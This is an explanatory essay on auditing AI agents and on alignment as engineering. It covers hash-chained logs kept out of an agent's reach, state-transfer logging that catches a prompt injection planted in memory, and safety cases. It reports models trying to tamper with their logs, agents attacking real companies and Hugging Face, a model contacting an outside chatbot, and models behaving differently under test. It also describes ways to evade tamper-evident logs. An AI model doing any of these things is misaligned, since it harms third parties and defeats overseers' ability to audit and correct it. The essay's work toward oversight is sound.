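Auditors usually look for gaps in a log by comparing it with a record from another source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim. To support the claim, an auditor would need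 evidence that the records cover every email the agent sent, including any that didn't go through the gateway.

If no source is complete, an auditor can sometimes estimate how many events all of them missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the refund tool's log contains 80 refunds and the payment service's log contains 70, with 56 in both. The refund tool's log then contains 80 percent of the refunds in the payment service's log. If it also contains 80 percent of all refunds, there were 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 refunds. The two logs contain 94 different refunds, so about six are in neither.

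Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by repeatedly killing the components that forwarded agents' logs. The estimated range included the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. If the 23 excluded runs are counted as failures, the success rate falls just below the study's 90 percent target. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the sources could not record, and the range then included the true number only 18.7 percent of the time. Nothing in the output indicated the problem, so someone has to check the design of the logs before trusting the estimate.

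Cryptography cannot show whether a log entry was true when it was written. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warned that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". If the refund agent writes that a customer has returned a kettle, a hash chain will preserve the entry whether or not the kettle arrived. It would also have preserved the Replit agent's false statement about the database. An entry from the warehouse scanner is better evidence of the return because the refund agent does not write it.

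A log can be unaltered, complete and accurate but still of little use to its reader. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and searched for the safety check that had evaluated the resulting command. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of a dedicated safety-check field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the log and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2 percent of cases.

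### Why the recorder must be out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can omit or invent entries, and the chain will still pass every check because the agent also calculates the fingerprints. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the software that runs the agent be able to write to the log, and that the storage accept new entries but no changes to existing ones.

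The shop's refund tool should therefore write the entry as the payment passes through it, using a password the agent cannot read. It should also send the entry to another machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine makes their scheme unnecessary, because an intruder then finds nothing worth altering on the first machine. Without such a connection, nothing protects the entries written after a break-in. They added that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it, and that prevention requires a medium nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. The astronomer Cliff Stoll had once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

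Separation of this kind can work against capable models. OpenAI reports that it observed models trying to manipulate their records during internal training and evaluation runs, but none of these attempts affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

Like a reference monitor, the recorder has to sit at a checkpoint that every action passes through. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not aim for a complete log, because an action that bypasses the checkpoint leaves no entry. They suggest that special hardware could prove to outsiders that the checkpoint was running unmodified, published code, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

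The shop's own staff can still alter a log that the agent cannot reach, so a customer in a dispute with the shop depends on a fingerprint of the log held by someone outside the shop.

### Recording what moves between an agent's stores

Most agent logs list tool calls, but such a list can omit the cause of a bad call. Suppose a fraudster emails a shop's refund agent on Monday, claiming that shop policy now grants every complainant 200 euros. The agent pays nothing that day but saves the claim to its memory. On Friday it reads the note and pays 200 euros to a different customer with a trivial complaint. The log of tool calls shows an ordinary refund within the agent's spending limit.

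Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, would record each movement of information inside the agent's software as well. They distinguish four stores: the text the model is currently reading, the history of the session, the long-term memory, and the outside environment, such as files and web pages. Information moves between them in eight ways:

| Transfer | What moves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
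| Observation | Tool results and web pages reach the model | They contain planted instructions |
| Context assembly | The software loads rules and memories | An outdated or planted note comes back |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | The summary omits a user's restriction |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | Nobody has checked it |
| Consolidation | The software merges memories | A claim loses its source and looks more authoritative |
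| Action | The agent changes something outside | It lacks permission |
| Rollback | The software restores an earlier state | Part of the abandoned work survives |
| Delegation | A second agent receives a task | It receives too much power or tainted data |

At every transfer, the software around the model writes a hash-chained entry to a store that the agent cannot modify. The entry records identifiers for the input and output, the content's source and trust level, who authorised the step and which checks ran. An auditor can follow the identifiers from Friday's refund back to the note in memory, and from there to Monday's email.

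Shah and Kathrotia ran their software 20,000 times to measure the overhead. Seven of the transfers took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds, because the software compares the text before and after compaction. An entry averages 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, not counting the full texts the entries refer to.

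They then tested detection on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained six kinds of faults, such as a dropped restriction or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7 percent | 0 percent |
| Standard tracing records | 23.3 percent | 35.0 percent |
| State transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7 percent | 0 percent |
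| State transfers, full record | 98.3 percent | 0 percent |

The fixed checks missed only restrictions that were lost when a summary paraphrased them, because software cannot detect such losses by matching names and numbers. The full records also made it possible to trace 98.3 percent of the faulty runs to the exact step where the fault began. When the researchers removed the fields that link outputs to their inputs, which ordinary logs lack, that figure fell to 48.3 percent.

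The comparison favours the new design because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that its fields describe. The tool-call log did not record changes in memory, so it could hardly detect them. Agents in real use will also fail in ways that the fields do not cover. The timings cover only the fixed checks, and recognising a paraphrased restriction requires another call to a model. That call is far slower, and a planted instruction may mislead the model. Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested the design on live agents in production.

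An attacker may also get around tamper-evident logs by steering the agent onto a path that the software does not record, or by flooding them with entries until the important ones are hard to find.

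## Should alignment be treated as an engineering discipline?

Engineers can specify, test and repair a hash chain or a refund cap much as they would any other software. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do the same for a model's alignment. People who say that alignment should be an engineering discipline may be making any of three claims:

1. Safety belongs to whole systems, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone.
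2. Ordinary engineering methods are enough to align models.
3. Alignment research should meet engineering's standards of evidence before anyone relies on it.

The claims are largely independent. A cap on refunds can make a shop's system safe even if nobody knows how to align the model inside it. Someone who doubts that any known method could align a very capable model has a strong reason to demand better evidence.

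### Safety as a property of whole systems

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange AI systems on a scale according to how much of the work the AI does. A self-driving car is at one end. Conventional engineering surrounds its AI, and engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check it from outside, as in the Simplex design. A general language model with a prompt and some tools is at the other end. Developers of such systems tend to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

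Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong way round. Reinforcement learning can suppress a model's harmful outputs, but they expect it to remain imperfect because there are very many defects and each is rare. A system with a definite purpose is easier to reason about. A shop that uses AI to handle refunds, for example, can list what might go wrong, estimate what each failure would cost, and work out how reliable each part has to be. They therefore want regulators to concentrate on deployed systems and encourage or require external monitoring, separation between parts and safe fallbacks. They admit that checking a language model's work will often take more AI, so the checker will have some of the same problems.

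In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson set out an influential systems theory of accidents. She pointed to accidents in which every part met its specification, whereas older theories explained an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. For example, NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software interpreted a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs behaved normally and the software followed its requirements, but the requirements did not account for the signal.

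Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and machines each enforce limits on the level below them, and each relies on feedback to know what is happening there. An accident happens when this arrangement fails to enforce a limit. Her method of analysis, called STPA, looks for four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Unsafe control action | Example from the shop |
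|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | The monitor lets a fraudulent refund through |
| Someone takes an action that creates a danger | The monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a database |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shop suspends the agent after the money has gone |
| The action ends too soon or goes on too long | A hold on a payment expires before an employee has read the claim |

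Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this field. The theory fits the Hugging Face incident well. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders repaired a compromised service but lacked information that another team had held since May. Investigators looking for the faulty component would find the service but miss that this information had not reached the responders.

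Leveson's method is less helpful for deciding which limits to enforce, because it starts from losses that people have already agreed to prevent. She also developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, which do not look for ways around their controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is another reason to look beyond the model. Suppose someone asks for an email telling a colleague to open a link before an urgent deadline. If this is a phishing attack, the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners. They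 also point out that a company can judge an account's intentions more easily from hundreds of past requests than from one, which is an argument for offline monitoring.

Their argument is narrower than the title suggests. They apply it mainly to misuse by people, say it holds less strongly for accidents and prompt injection, and accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, is harmful in any context. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. The 2026 incidents support this reply because missing context was not always the problem, as when Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

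Practitioners often state the systems view more boldly. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". That system can only label pictures, however clever its model is. Some developers of software for controlling agents go further and call alignment itself an architecture problem. They have a stake in that view because it presents the kind of product they build as the solution.

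The hot dog example holds because the system can do almost nothing. People buy a general agent because it can run programs, write to strangers and use tools that nobody listed beforehand. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineering happens "downstream", where engineers know the context of use, such as the roads and weather a car will encounter. Research on frontier models (the most capable ones) happens "upstream", before anyone has settled on a use, and covers questions such as whether a model could evade human control. The systems argument is strongest for an agent with a narrow job, like the refund agent. When thousands of companies will put one model to different uses, somebody also has to examine the model itself, because all their systems share it.

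### The case that outside controls are not enough

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, identifies the biggest point of disagreement as OpenAI's assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction. He does not see how it can. If he is right, the limits around a model will become less effective as the model becomes better at finding ways past them. A rough calculation shows what that would mean for a company that runs a million sessions:

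```
harmful actions = sessions × attempts per session × share the controls miss

today's model:          1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 =  10
more capable model:     1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 200
```

To get back to ten harmful actions with the more capable model, the company would need to either restore its controls or improve the model's alignment enough to make attempts twenty times rarer. The numbers are invented, but because the two factors are multiplied, progress on one can compensate for losses on the other.

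Some controls do not weaken in this way as agents become more capable. The refund cap holds however capable the agent is, as long as the agent cannot bypass it. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is more vulnerable to gains in capability. Sandboxes fall in between, because more capable models find more flaws in them, but people can also use those models to find and repair the flaws first.

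A second objection is that some AI failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers made this progress partly by studying collapsed bridges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers will not be able to learn this way from an AI capable of killing everyone. They would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on that attempt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this problem with those of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. For instance,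 engineers cannot reach a probe to repair it once it has left Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reason from engineering, but they choose the branches where mistakes are hardest to recover from. Their argument assumes that the dangerous failure would be final and that experience with earlier models is a poor guide to it. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against the second assumption, because OpenAI and Anthropic could study them, publish their findings and change their training. They are also some evidence for it, because Anthropic reports that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic had never tested with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

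Bloomfield and Rushby regard threats to humanity's existence as remote and call the attention they receive a distraction, partly because they think current technology is a long way from real intelligence. They wrote this in October 2025. Nine months later, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which makes their forecast look weaker. But they come close to the people they criticise when they write that an existential threat would call for massive assurance even if its probability were low, and that tests and protections built into the models fall far short of that standard.

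A third difficulty is specifying what the model should do. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that developers have to give an AI system a formal account of success, which usually differs from what they meant. If the shop rewards its agent for reducing complaints, the agent might pay every claim, even fraudulent ones. Even a correct goal may not be enough, because a system can learn to pursue something else that earned the same rewards in training. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that some barriers to specifying correct behaviour are theoretical, and that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but many practical instances are easy, so such a result wouldn't rule out useful checks.

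Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. It believes that its four hacking incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the systems view. Yet it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, and says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Anthropic then tested its newer models against that standard in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target.

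A fall from 80 to 30 percent shows that ordinary methods, such as new training exercises and tests, can reduce a known kind of misbehaviour. This reduction is far from enough to justify removing the other layers, and Anthropic describes the work as "unsettled science". *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) finds some truth in the argument that the remaining progress will come by itself because companies cannot sell agents that customers do not trust, but warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. Whether ordinary engineering will suffice therefore depends on the time available as well as the methods used.

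### Proof instead of testing

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Dalrymple and colleagues that testing alone cannot establish a high level of safety. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A car that drives a million miles without a failure might still fail three times per million miles. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

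An AI company could run a million copies of a model at once and accumulate three billion hours of testing in 125 days, so the amount of testing is a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft. The greater obstacle is that the tests may not resemble actual use. Customers will do things no tester thought of, attackers will search for the rare inputs that cause failure, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

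Dalrymple and colleagues propose to support safety claims with mathematics instead. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts, shown here for the refund agent:

| Part | What it does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings | How orders, payments, bank delays and fraudsters behave |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The chance of losing more than 2,000 euros in a day stays below one in 10,000 |
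| Verifier | Produces a proof, or a sound bound on the risk, that others can check | Software that checks the agent and its refund tool against the other two parts |

The guarantee is only as good as the first two parts. If the world model leaves out vouchers, the agent could give away any amount in vouchers without contradicting the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to overestimate danger when uncertain. They also want society to choose the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

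Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that certain faults in the landing software could not occur. The tool did not show that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower a 50 percent chance of failure only to 40 percent.

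The world models would also have to be extraordinarily detailed. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk from machines that make DNA. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, Dickson argues, researchers would have to simulate several years of activity in a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Self-driving cars are a more modest test, but despite heavy investment, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

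Martinez Suñe defends the approach by replying that its specification can contain probabilities, so it does not depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that the actual proposals are narrower than simulating a body. For example, a DNA machine that provably cannot make listed pathogens would need a list and a check, though it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach at greater length and treats Dickson's post as one of the two most substantial criticisms.

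Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson had criticised, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He would design new systems so that people can verify them, rather than try to verify existing ones. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attack by AI, and to have an untrusted AI deliver each design with a proof that a simple, trusted program can check. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026.

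That forecast proved correct. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs resolving a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s, with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Proofs are therefore becoming easier to write, and the difficulty of writing them has long been a practical reason they are so rarely used. Better provers do not establish which statements about the world are true or which outcomes people want, and Dickson's main objections concern those questions.

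Another comment on the post shows where proof is likely to help and where it is not. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database server, because the proof would need an accurate description of every system the program might reach. OpenAI could use the easier kind of proof on its own network barriers, and proving that they had no gap might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Proving that its agents could harm nobody once they were on the internet would require the harder kind.

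In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He also expects that developers who restricted themselves to verified tools would lose to competitors who built generally capable AI. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes removing that competitive pressure with a law banning AI of human-level generality unless its makers can give quantitative safety bounds, much as the law requires for drugs. But drug companies get their bounds from trials on people, without proving how a molecule acts in every body, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than it supports requiring proofs.

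### Safety cases

Safety engineers in several industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can contain a proof, but it can also combine tests, expert judgement and records of past failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the idea to AI and proposed using it in both company policy and government regulation.

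A small part of a safety case for the refund agent might look like this:

```
CLAIM      The agent cannot pay out more than 2,000 euros in a day.

ARGUMENT   Every payment goes through the refund tool, and
           the tool stops when the day's total reaches 2,000.

EVIDENCE   a) a review of the tool's code
           b) a list of every account that can make payments
           c) a daily comparison with the bank's records

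DOUBT      Could the agent issue vouchers instead?
```

The argument matters as much as the evidence because it explains why these three items are the right ones. A code review would be worthless if the agent could pay from another account, and item (b) is meant to rule that out. Resolving the doubt about vouchers requires changing either the system or the claim.

Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework for AI in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. If testers failed to make a model produce such an attack, the case still needs an argument that attackers would fail as well.

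They also object that AI developers have mostly written about safety cases for the moment of release, when they test a finished model and argue that it did nothing dangerous. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the machine is scrapped. Engineers call an aircraft engine safe because they chose its materials, layout and maintenance to reduce the risk, and the tests are only part of the evidence. The equivalent for a model would be to record why the developers chose its training data, rewards and architecture, and which dangers each choice was meant to reduce.

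A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases damage people's reasoning and that developers should simply gather evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks from the start of development. Greenblatt's worry still applies to any company that writes its safety case after choosing the release date.

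On 28 September 2026, a week after a research model contacted an outside chatbot during training, OpenAI published guidelines that apply the idea earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

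卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
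- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines also call for tamper-proof transcripts and for performance reviews that hold the leaders of a run accountable for its safety. The dissenting report is a useful defence against safety that exists only on paper, since it gives one person the job of finding faults. But that person, the reviewers and the people with a veto all work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

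A few days later, David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced that he had left. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants and are not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the company's culture of hurrying from launch to launch more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Feakins and colleagues argue similarly in the engineering literature that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it.

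### Alignment against the marks of a mature field

**Specifications.** The engineers of the taxiing aircraft could specify how far it may stray from the centre line. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe desired behaviour in prose, and no instrument measures whether a model has followed them. Anthropic plans to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious contradictions of the constitution that Claude can detect. This gives the document some practical force, but Claude, which does the checking, is a product of the same training. A field can state its goals in prose and still count as engineering. Feakins and colleagues note that British safety regulation sets goals and lets each operator argue how it meets them. This works when the operator can support the argument with something measurable.

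Public data on AI failures has improved quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of incidents, including the behaviour of individual agents, and Anthropic is establishing a regular process for publishing more. But each company chooses its own categories and thresholds, so their figures can't be added together. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. A useful incident rate also needs a suitable denominator, such as miles driven for road crashes. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by its 481 million transcripts would be misleading, because most of those runs probably never gave a model the opportunity to attack anyone.

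Engineering relies partly on predictable components. A builder can look up the load a steel beam will bear, and another beam of the same grade will behave the same way. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developers discover only afterwards, as happened when GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. In Anthropic's reruns, the same model also made different choices from the same starting point. Engineers handle unpredictable things, such as wind and human operators, by measuring the variation, adding a margin and limiting the consequences, as a refund cap limits losses. This method fails when nobody knows how large the variation can be.

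OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a general standard for how an organisation manages its AI, which does not define how a safe model behaves. AI companies' own rules compare poorly with those of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. These scores reflect only the documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

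*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* prompted a dispute about whether anyone can call a model safe without a safety standard. One commenter compared such a model to a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally strong with or without a standard for rods, but it would be foolish to rely on it without one. On this view, a model could be safe without a standard, but people would lack good grounds for trusting it.

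METR and Redwood Research have examined incidents from inside AI companies, but only with the companies' agreement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would place permanent examiners inside these companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It would also give government agencies and laboratories six months to set a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Nuclear facilities already have such categories. Applying the scale to AI may be harder than writing it. Reactor inspectors know which measurements indicate danger, whereas Anthropic's own researchers initially misjudged why its models had attacked real systems.

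A lift manufacturer knows roughly when a court will hold it liable. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to think of safety as a model property partly because it would make liability clear, since a company would pay only if its model's guarantees failed. If safety depends on the whole system, responsibility is spread among the developer, the business that built the agent and the user, much as the Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver. The systems view is probably right about how accidents happen, but it makes it harder to decide who pays. According to the November proposal, legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons can also shield AI companies when their models fail in military use.

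Alignment therefore falls short on all six criteria, though by different amounts. Lawmakers could require inspections, set liability rules and standardize incident reports within a few years, because they can follow examples from other industries. Predictable models and measurable specifications depend on research that cannot be counted on to succeed by any given date.

### What to do while the evidence is incomplete

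A nuclear operator that cannot complete its safety case doesn't get permission to start the reactor. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases do not meet that standard, and its own leaders decide whether a run may go ahead anyway. Demanding engineering's standards of evidence leads to very different policies, depending on what should happen until those standards are met.

Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers once a model passes some threshold of capability or risk. Applied strictly today, this rule could stop the most advanced training, since no developer can offer the guarantees they describe. Supporters of a pause see that as a reason to adopt it. Opponents can answer that researchers learn how models fail partly by building them, as engineers did with bridges, and that a standard nobody can meet might drive the work to places with weaker rules.

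Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is more permissive, because a company can use an unproven model inside a system that limits the damage. The shop could keep paying refunds of up to 200 euros. But their proposals focus on deployed systems, whereas the attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies in Anthropic's exercises all came from models under test. Korzekwa (2023) warned in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulating AI fail to confront the realities of building powerful systems safely. A rule that applies only when a product reaches customers would have come too late for any of these attacks. If regulators adopt the systems view, they will have to treat a training run or an evaluation as a system in use, with its own hazards, limits and safety case.
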